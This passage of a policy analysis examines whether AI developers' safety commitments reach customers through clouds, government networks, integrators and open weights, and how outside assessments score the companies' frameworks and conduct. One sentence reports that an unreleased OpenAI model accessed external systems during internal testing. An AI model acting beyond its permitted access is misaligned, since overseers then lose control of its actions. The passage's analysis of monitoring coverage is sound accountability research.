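Nobody has reported an exception. Google did not answer that its reviewers had approved the help, which is weak evidence that they never considered it. If the company regularly exempts small accounts, that would be a standing exception that its published Principles do not mention.

Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, seven months after the request. The revision applies only to what the company has done since then. A reader who checked just the current Principles would wrongly conclude that there had been no rule to break in July 2024.

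Even if Google is right that it followed its Principles, it is unclear what their ban on weapons was meant to prevent. A ban that lets staff help an army recognize soldiers, as long as the army's account is small, might still stop Google from building a weapon, but it would do little to keep Google's AI out of weapons that others build. Anyone who thought the ban was meant to keep Google's AI out of all weapons would consider it ineffective.

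On the public evidence, Google may have ignored its own rule, but this is unproved, and it is about as likely that the rule did not cover this channel. The former employee connects the request to Israel's operations in Gaza but, as the Post notes, cites no specific evidence. It is also unproved that CloudEx worked for the IDF on this footage, that the footage was used to select targets, or that Google's advice changed anything. Neither the IDF nor CloudEx answered the Post's questions. The SEC complaint adds little evidence, because anyone can file one and the agency does not have to investigate. The former employee also alleges that Google misled its investors, which is a separate legal question.

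The former employee also alleged more broadly, in a statement to the Post, that Google's ethics reviews were "robust" except "when it came to Israel and Gaza". One support request cannot establish a double standard without a comparison with how Google handled similar requests from other armies.

Later retellings have not strengthened the case. The Jerusalem Post based its article on the Washington Post's report, so the two count as one source. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2026), a letter to Google's chief executive, cites the Washington Post's report to support the claim that Israel's military and its contractors have used Google's AI for targeting in Gaza, but the report does not establish that.

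Google has access to the full support ticket, the contract behind the account and the instructions it gave its support staff, which together would resolve most of the open questions. A company can investigate its own customers, as Microsoft did in 2025 after the Guardian reported that Israel was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The month after opening its inquiry, Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense from some services, citing its terms against mass surveillance of civilians.

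## How does a safety commitment reach a customer?

Microsoft could cut off the Israeli unit because it ran the service and had a contract with the customer. AI developers often lack one or both, because another company may host the model, sign up the customer, or build the model into its own product. Which promises still hold, and who can enforce them, depends on how the customer gets the model.

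One of Anthropic's safety rules can be traced through documents from its development to the company's customers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had finished an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, one of the goals on its safety roadmap. On June 9, with Claude Fable 5, it began keeping business customers' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days, even where it had previously stored nothing. The timing suggests that the study led to the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it would miss them.

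The rule appears in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models that the company thinks need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which are part of the contract, bind customers to the rule by having them agree to the storage and to safety reviews. Cloud providers then have to build the rule into their own services, and someone at the customer's organization has to accept it. According to Google Cloud's abuse monitoring page, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, a user with the right administrative permission must accept a safety addendum on the organization's behalf before anyone can switch on one of these models. That user may work in IT and have no say in how the organization uses the model.

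### What travels with the model and what somebody has to carry

In advice to public-sector customers, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, distinguishes between the refusals a developer trains into its model, the developer's usage policy, and the cloud platform's own abuse detection. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so every copy of the model includes them.

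The results of pre-release tests also apply to the models customers use, up to a point. If a developer finds that a model cannot help design a pathogen, the finding holds for every identical copy. But customers can often fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals. Microsoft therefore runs a separate safety evaluation on models fine-tuned on Azure, its cloud service, and records only whether each one is fit to deploy. Developers also test models together with filters, so a customer who gets the model without the filter has a different system from the one tested.

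Someone has to pass usage limits on to customers and carry out the monitoring. A usage policy binds only those who have agreed to it, and its limits often concern purposes that can't be identified from a request to the model. In the terms collected in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, for example, Stability AI forbids customers to use its image generators for law enforcement or asylum processes, but a request for a picture may look the same whether it comes from a police force or an advertising agency. Monitoring requires access to the prompts, the staff or software to examine them, and the authority to act on the findings, and these may belong to three different companies.

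### Who does what in each channel

The table compares the main channels under the companies' published terms. A negotiated contract can change almost any of the entries.

| Channel | Whose usage policy governs | Who runs the safety stack | Who can see use | Who can suspend service | Flow-down terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Anthropic, but less for customers with zero retention | Anthropic | Customer's users must follow the policy; resale needs approval |
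| Azure: OpenAI's models | Microsoft's code of conduct and product terms | Microsoft | Microsoft; OpenAI gets no prompts | Microsoft | None specific to OpenAI in Microsoft's model terms |
| Azure: Claude | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; Microsoft controls the Azure account | As for direct sales |
| Amazon Bedrock: Claude | Anthropic's and AWS's | AWS runs abuse detection; Anthropic's classifiers also apply to its most capable models | AWS | Anthropic by contract; AWS in practice | As for direct sales |
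| Google Cloud (formerly Vertex AI): Claude | Anthropic's | Google, with tools from Anthropic for the most capable models | Google; Anthropic too for some models | Google and Anthropic | As for direct sales |
| Government or classified cloud | Depends on the contract | The cloud's operator or the agency | The operator or the agency; the developer only by agreement | The operator; the developer if the contract allows | Depends on the contract, which is seldom public |
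| Integrator | The developer's, if the contracts pass it on | The integrator and whoever hosts the model | Mainly the integrator and the host | The integrator and the host; the developer can act against the integrator | Vary from a general duty to detailed requirements |
| Downloadable weights | The license | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody can recall a copy | Some licenses bind later users |

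#### Commercial clouds

Two developers can have opposite arrangements on the same cloud. Microsoft itself hosts OpenAI's models on Azure and filters the prompts and answers. When its software detects signs of abuse, Microsoft may have a sample reviewed, first by AI and then, if necessary, by its employees. OpenAI does not receive the prompts.

Customers pay for Claude through Azure, but Anthropic is still the seller and operator, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026), which cites Microsoft's documentation. Customers can run some Claude models on Azure's hardware and others only on Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both options as services that Anthropic operates, and even on Azure's hardware Anthropic reviews the content that its safety systems flag. An outsider can therefore infer little about who monitors a customer's use of a model from the fact that the customer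 bought it through Azure.

On Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, Anthropic sells Claude under Anthropic's own terms. Customers and their users must follow its usage policy and answer reasonable questions about who they are and what they are doing, and Anthropic may suspend them for violations. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* assigns the monitoring to AWS. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and it does not share the stored prompts and answers with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore depends largely on AWS to find violations.

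Google Cloud, by contrast, requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic writes that its policies for these models "follow the model" onto every platform. The usage policy and the standard 30-day period do, but different people read the records on each platform.

Google monitors some other companies' models more closely than most of its own. It logs all prompts and answers for the most capable Claude and OpenAI models, unless the customer has an approved exemption. For most Gemini models, it may log prompts only after a classifier detects something suspicious, and customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Large organizations are presumably the most likely to negotiate such an agreement, so many of Google's biggest customers may be exempt. Google publishes this exemption as a general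 rule, so it is closer to a channel that a safety commitment doesn't cover than to a broken promise.

#### Government and classified clouds

It can be hard even to find out that a government is using a developer's model. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that the US Department of Defense had 83 active contracts for generative AI. None named OpenAI as a contractor, but its work might not have been visible if a partner held the main contract. OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, and Microsoft and Palantir had a partnership to bring GPT-4 to defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments. The Pentagon had also used OpenAI's models through Azure.

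The big clouds' commercial terms are a poor guide to these deals. A classified network is normally cut off from the internet, so the developer cannot monitor its use from its own offices. It needs staff with security clearances, or reports from the operator or the agency, which it gets only if the contract provides for them. The model still refuses what it was trained to refuse, unless the developer has supplied a version trained to refuse less.

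#### Integrators and flow-down terms

An integrator builds a developer's model into a system for a customer, as Palantir did with Claude. The developer may have no contract with the final customer, so it relies on flow-down terms, which require the integrator to pass the developer's rules on to that customer.

These terms vary a lot in strength. Anthropic's standard terms require a customer's users to follow the usage policy and make the customer defend Anthropic against claims that arise when users break it. Cohere, a Canadian developer, treats any breach by a user as the customer's own. The customer must report the breach immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting off the user's access.

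The image-model developer Black Forest Labs goes further in the model-specific terms that Microsoft publishes for Azure. A customer who builds an application with Black Forest Labs' models must bind the application's users to an enforceable agreement that protects Black Forest Labs at least as well as these terms do. The customer must also monitor for abuse and cut off any user it knows to be in breach.

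The same terms give Black Forest Labs, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI the right to enforce their conditions directly against Azure's customers, even though Microsoft makes the sale. Mistral, a French developer, also has its own conditions on Azure, but the published terms give it no such right, so enforcement seems to depend on whether Microsoft chooses to act.

Even a strict flow-down term is hard to enforce if the developer cannot see the final customer. The developer would normally hear of a breach from the integrator, which may lose a contract by reporting it. The developer would rely less on the integrator if it had a right to audit or could see some of the use directly, but the standard terms of Anthropic and Black Forest Labs include neither. The closest provision is Anthropic's right to ask customers for information.

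#### Downloadable weights and Meta's exception

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines, with or without safeguards. The developer is left with the license, which it can enforce only if it learns of a violation and can reach the violator. A cloud provider that hosts an open model could monitor its use, but may choose to monitor it less than a closed model. AWS keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from this rule.

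Meta's Llama models are the best-known case of an exception for open weights. Their terms prohibit uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta publicly announced an exception for a whole class of customers: US agencies working on defense and national security, and the contractors supporting them. In September 2025 it extended the exception to several allied countries and to NATO.

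The exception mattered to organizations that comply with licenses, such as large defense contractors, and may have encouraged them to build on Llama. A military willing to ignore the license could already run the model without Meta knowing.

Meta has publicly waived its military ban on Llama for American defense contractors, but in 2026 Microsoft's terms for Llama 3 and Llama 4 on Azure still contained the ban without this exception, and gave Meta the right to enforce it. On this wording alone, an American defense contractor using Llama through Azure would be in breach. Meta is unlikely to enforce the ban against these contractors, and Microsoft may have separate agreements with them. But a contractor relying on the published terms would not learn of the exception, and a critic relying on them would mistake permitted use for a violation. The terms also leave it unclear whether Meta still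 intends the permission to apply to every version of Llama.

### How customers reduce the developer's view

Hospitals, banks and law firms often have legal reasons to keep outsiders away from their data, and cloud providers and developers offer them several ways to do so. These options weaken monitoring even in channels that the developer or cloud provider can normally monitor well.

Zero data retention means that the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. Filters can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but nobody can later connect it with other requests. The term does not always mean that the provider stores nothing. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several features that customers must avoid or switch off to get zero data retention. For example, if a customer lets the model use Google Search, Google stores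 the search queries for up to three days for debugging, not to look for abuse.

On Azure, eligible customers can apply for modified abuse monitoring. Once Microsoft approves, it no longer stores their prompts for human review. Automated review may continue, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. According to an answer on Microsoft's support site, customers need a separate approval, for modified content filtering, before they can fully override or disable the default filter. A customer with both approvals would have much less monitoring and filtering than the standard service provides, but the model would still refuse whatever its developer had trained it to refuse.

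The companies disclose that these approved exceptions exist, but generally not who has them. An outsider can read Microsoft's standard description of its monitoring without knowing whether it applies to a particular agency or company.

Anthropic's 30-day rule conflicted with the same demand for privacy. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required storage. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them and, when it released Fable 5.1, announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will still scan the records for signs of serious misuse, but they will send warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

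Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. On Bedrock, this option lasts through December 31, 2026. Some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their own business customers, so exceptions, like restrictions, can pass from one contract to the next. The usage policy and the real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the option if it finds misuse.

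Sending warnings to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank employee's password and uses the bank's account to plan cyberattacks, the bank will want to know, and its security team may be better placed than Anthropic's to investigate. Sending warnings to the customer makes much less sense when its management has ordered the forbidden use. An agency that had decided to use a model for prohibited surveillance would receive the warnings about itself, and if Anthropic relied on the agency to review them, it might never learn of the violation.

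The 30-day rule reached the contracts and the cloud platforms, and customers objected to it. This doesn't fit the simplest picture of decoupling, in which safety staff write a rule and the sales side ignores it. Anthropic then changed how the rule would work for the customers who found it hardest to accept. Whether the change weakens the rule's purpose depends on how well the automated systems work and what customers do with the warnings, and the scheme is too new for anyone outside the company to know.

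### What safety frameworks mean by deployment

A promise not to release a dangerous model can cover every sales channel, because the developer applies it before any customer gets the model. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. That promise does not distinguish between direct sales and sales through a partner. OpenAI also requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, even if it does not plan to deploy the model.

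The individual safeguards are less uniform. In biology and chemistry, high capability triggers protections against misuse only for external deployment, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch's commentary on the 2025 version. External deployment would ordinarily include use by a government agency or a cloud customer, but not by OpenAI's own staff. AI Lab Watch welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. But it found the proposed safeguards against this risk worrying and inadequate, and noted that only cyber capabilities trigger them.

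OpenAI has since described the scope of its safety work more broadly. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its most advanced models. In August, the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A rule covering only external releases would not have applied to that incident.

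Anthropic puts its safety policy and its detailed rules for cloud customers in separate documents. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a roadmap of safety goals, rules for regular risk reports and their external review, and a section on governance. The detailed customer rules are in the contract terms and the policies for Covered Models. To find out what happens on Bedrock, a reader has to consult those documents and then Amazon's.

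Safety frameworks can leave unclear whether another company's monitoring counts as the developer's own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Its term for safeguards against misuse, such as fine-tuning, filters on inputs and outputs, and usage monitoring, is "deployment measures". Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it is present in every channel, but somebody has to run the filters and monitoring in each one. The assessment does not compare channels, but it found that companies' commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether the companies had kept them. A promise to monitor use is hard to check unless it specifies who will do the monitoring.

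Internal use is starting to get more attention than sales through partners. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that include how they manage risk when they deploy models internally. A developer can meet that requirement without making clear who would notice if a government customer misused the same model in a classified cloud.

### Calculating how much use a promise covers

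Take an imaginary developer whose published policy is to monitor all use of its models for abuse. All the figures in this example are invented. Half of the use comes directly to the developer, which monitors all of it. Commercial clouds account for 30 percent of use, and the cloud providers monitor 60 percent of that, since some customers have exemptions. Government clouds account for 15 percent, of which their operators monitor a tenth. The remaining 5 percent comes from downloaded weights, which nobody monitors. The share of all use that somebody monitors is then:

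(50% × 1.0) + (30% × 0.6) + (15% × 0.1) + (5% × 0) = 50% + 18% + 1.5% + 0% = 69.5%

The policy is supposed to cover all use, but nobody monitors 30.5 percent of that use. Most of the unmonitored use may be harmless, and the usage policy may still bind those customers by contract. The developer may catch less than 69.5 percent of misuse, because monitoring misses things and people who intend to misuse a model have a reason to choose an unmonitored channel.

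Monitoring in a small channel can also change greatly with little effect on the total. If the operators of the government clouds stopped monitoring, the total would fall by only 1.5 percentage points, to 68 percent. However, a rule against using the model to select military targets mostly concerns government customers. If 80 percent of the use relevant to this rule takes place in government clouds, where 10 percent is monitored, and 20 percent in commercial clouds, where 60 percent is monitored, coverage is 80% × 0.1 + 20% × 0.6, or 20 percent. The developer could truthfully report that most use of its models is monitored, even though nobody monitored four-fifths of the use relevant to the rule.

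## How well do AI companies keep their published commitments?

AI developers rarely publish the figures needed to calculate how well they keep their commitments, so researchers rely mostly on documents that the companies chose to release. These documents are much more useful for checking some commitments than others.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024, but nobody set up a way to check whether they complied.

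*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

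The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 45.

This fits the pattern in other industries, where companies that adopted a policy late did less to implement it. But the September group included firms such as Palantir and Salesforce, which do not mainly build advanced models, so some of the commitments were a poor fit for them. Inflection, a small developer that signed in July, scored only 37 percent. A company's size and type may explain its score as much as its signing date does.

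Scores also varied widely by commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies whose models produce neither received credit automatically.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did, and a detailed account of their security could help a thief. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected. The study therefore cannot test whether companies keep promises more often when outsiders can check them, although its results give that impression.

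Some of the zero scores may be for commitments that didn't apply to the model being scored. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model as of December 2024, whether or not it was powerful enough to be covered.

Credit can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave it for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

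Two of the 30 indicators relate indirectly to companies' commercial divisions. Every company except Apple published uses for which its models are inappropriate. But only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required public evidence that such a team existed and had adequate resources or the authority to act. Publishing limits without showing that anyone has the power to enforce them looks like decoupling. However, the trust and safety indicator may mostly reflect how companies describe their teams, since OpenAI failed it despite having the best overall score and Inflection passed it with one of the worst. Neither indicator covers whether customers' contracts include the published limits.

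### What the safety frameworks promise

Safety frameworks are longer and more technical than the White House text. Stelling and colleagues compared 12 of them with the way airlines, nuclear plants and banks manage risk, scoring each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary). Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, which suggests that many of the low scores are due more to companies' choices than to technical difficulty.

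These scores measure what companies promise, not whether they keep those promises. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or do careful work that its framework never mentions. Stelling and colleagues mark a company down for writing that it "may consider" a step, but the same wording protects the company from any later charge of non-compliance. Companies could therefore achieve perfect compliance by weakening their promises enough.

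Ten of the 12 frameworks have at least moderately clear procedures for deciding whether a model may go ahead. Far fewer assign anyone to check that people follow those procedures. Eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. No company has a central department that coordinates all its AI risk management. Some companies may have internal checks that they don't publish.

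Stelling and colleagues also report an apparent breach at xAI. The company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report a model's abilities and test results. xAI's draft framework, published in February, had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The final version, published in August, left out the draft's specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded. Whether xAI broke its commitments depends on whether the draft counted as company policy or was only a proposal.

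### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. They had 37 indicators to consider and could weigh them as they saw fit. The evidence included published policies, benchmark results and a company survey, which five of the nine companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

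Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh since the previous edition, which the institute announced in December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Meta is now fourth.

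The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers who publish their weights and leave customers to add the controls they need. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the panel disagreed. These are reasons to give little weight to the difference between a C and a C+, but they hardly explain the gap between Anthropic's and xAI's grades.

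The table compares the results for companies that appear in at least two of the assessments, along with xAI's. 

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House indicators met | Stelling and colleagues: strength of framework | Future of Life Institute: overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
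| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead on all three measures. The other companies' rankings depend more on the method. Meta's framework scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because it describes risks and monitoring more explicitly, but the index, which also considers what companies do, puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

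The index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which offer other developers' models to many customers through their cloud platforms. It grades Google DeepMind, the company's research division, but not Google Cloud. All three assessments give each company a single result, with no separate score for its commercial division.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Low scores are one sign of trouble, but a company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger. Anthropic's case is the best documented because the company explained its change at length.

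Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied safeguards to what a model could do. A model able to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. The company described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind.

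Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that language and split the safeguards into two lists. Anthropic promises to carry out the first list whatever its rivals do, including the protections it already had against chemical and biological misuse. The second list recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing model weights, and Anthropic does not promise to adopt these alone. The company also added a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals that it does not regard as binding.

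Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models arrived before the results. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined them loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

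Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

#### How firm the old promise was

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had an escape clause. The original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the common impression that the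 pledge was binding.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's rewrite at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, argues that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, disagreed about whether anyone had promised a unilateral pause. One quoted an earlier description of such policies, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and thought it would be odd if this depended, without saying so, on everyone else delaying too.

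The footnote matters to whether Anthropic broke its word, but less to whether the policy had its intended effect on outsiders, who credited the company with a firmer promise than it had made.

#### Whether the rewrite was an improvement

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later accepted it, with reservations. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a company that breaks a public promise to pause attracts far more scrutiny than one that admits high risk in a published report and carries on. They also worry that competitors will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to remove from the public version of its reports, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

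In its defense, they compare three options Anthropic had. It could keep the pledge and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the pledge and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the pledge and say so. They prefer the third option, partly because they never thought a pause was likely.

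This argument is persuasive if the choice really was between an honest but weak promise and a strong one that nobody would keep. But Williams and Freund also name some commitments that Anthropic could easily have made on its own, such as requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Competition does not explain why these are missing.

In this case, Anthropic revised its policy. It says it did so before its models reached the higher levels, so by its own account it had not broken the old version. Outsiders can't fully check that, because the company itself decided whether a model had passed a threshold. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy even gave it a reason not to declare that one had, because it might then have needed to add very expensive safeguards or pause.

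The pledge was potentially the most important promise Anthropic had made for its commercial side, because it covered every channel. No public evidence shows that sales staff asked for the change. The person who led the change worked on safety policy, and the people responsible for the rule accepted the competitive argument. When the people responsible for a rule change it for competitive reasons, there may be no gap between policy and practice.

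#### What Anthropic has done since

The early record under the new policy is mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company, by its own assessment, met one of its non-binding goals on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match everything found by the hundreds of participants in its public reward program. Later that month, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered questions from METR, which tests AI models, about the method behind the company's risk reports.

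On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). No binding promise required Anthropic to pause, so it can also resume whenever it likes. Because the pause applies only to general release, the company could still sell new models to selected customers.

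Anthropic's openness about the change counts in its favor. Stelling and colleagues contrast its long public explanation with revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind that came without a clear justification. They warn that in such cases outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or is backsliding, especially when it changes its rules shortly before a major release. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, made a similar complaint about earlier changes around the release of Claude 4 Opus.

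### What staff say about working on safety

Interviews can reveal what companies do not publish. The 25 interviews by Ali and colleagues in 2023 remain the clearest account of how launches, metrics and reorganizations hold ethics staff back. Individuals had to raise concerns themselves, at personal risk.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes similar staff with little authority over products. They found it much easier to get a measure adopted when they could present it as preparation for regulation or as a matter of product quality. If the same is true in sales, a privacy clause backed by law would probably get into contracts more reliably than a voluntary limit on surveillance.

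Staff whose job is to defend ethics may blame others for their own failures. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, the 2025 study of product managers, helps check their account because it covers the people they argue with. The two groups have different interests but describe much the same obstacles, which makes the account more credible.

OpenAI broke up three safety teams in less than two years, according to The Next Web. The Superalignment team, to which OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of its computing power in 2023, ended in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, 16 months after creating it.

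By August 2026 OpenAI had also lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Turnover alone is poor evidence that a company neglects safety. OpenAI replaced the head of its revenue organization in the same round of changes, and that doesn't show it had lost interest in revenue. Reorganizing can also bring safety staff closer to decisions. The latest change, a merger of safety with research, was described as offering a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to The Next Web.

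By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. Digital Market Reports wrote that Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Both statements are too general to weigh easily against each other. Robinson was well placed to see how the company tested its models and described the results. But his description of the culture does not show that OpenAI broke any particular rule, and his job may not have involved government contracts or cloud partners. In its reply, OpenAI did not identify a launch or sale that it had delayed.

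### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave in protest are more likely to speak in public than people who are content. As an invented example, suppose that a company has 200 safety staff and that 20 of them believe commercial pressure overrides their work. If a fifth of the unhappy staff speak out and only one in a hundred of the others do, the public will hear on average from four critics and about two defenders. If 100 of the 200 are unhappy, the public will hear from 20 critics and one defender. Most of the testimony is critical in both cases, although unhappy staff are a small minority in the first. The number of critics is more informative than their share of the testimony, but only if one knows how many people work there.

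Selection effects can also hide problems. Current employees may stay silent for fear of losing their jobs or shares, and former employees may have signed agreements not to criticize the company. Researchers who interview ethics staff can reach only companies that employ some. Successful safety work is also hard to see, because a company has little reason to announce that it turned down a customer, and the staff who persuaded it usually can't disclose it.

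A larger gap is that hardly anyone has asked sales staff about these policies. The interview studies cover ethics workers and product managers, and the best-known departures from OpenAI were of research and safety staff, so most of what is known about the sales side comes from people outside it. A government sales manager could say whether the usage policy ever comes up in negotiations and who decides when a customer objects to it.

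### Differences between companies and differences within them

The three assessments give good evidence that companies differ, at least in what they promise and disclose, but very little evidence about whether divisions within a company differ. To show a difference between divisions, a researcher would have to check the same commitment in two parts of one company and find that one part kept it and the other did not. A single score can't show this, because a company whose researchers keep every promise and whose sales staff keep none could get the same score as one that keeps half its promises in every division.

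The staff accounts describe a divide between safety staff and the teams that build and launch products, rather than sales teams. Sales teams face some of the same pressures, such as deadlines and revenue targets, but their work differs in ways that could make them better or worse at keeping commitments. Outsiders notice a missing model card within hours of a public launch, whereas a missing contract term may never come to light. But lawyers review contracts and may catch an omission that a product team would miss.

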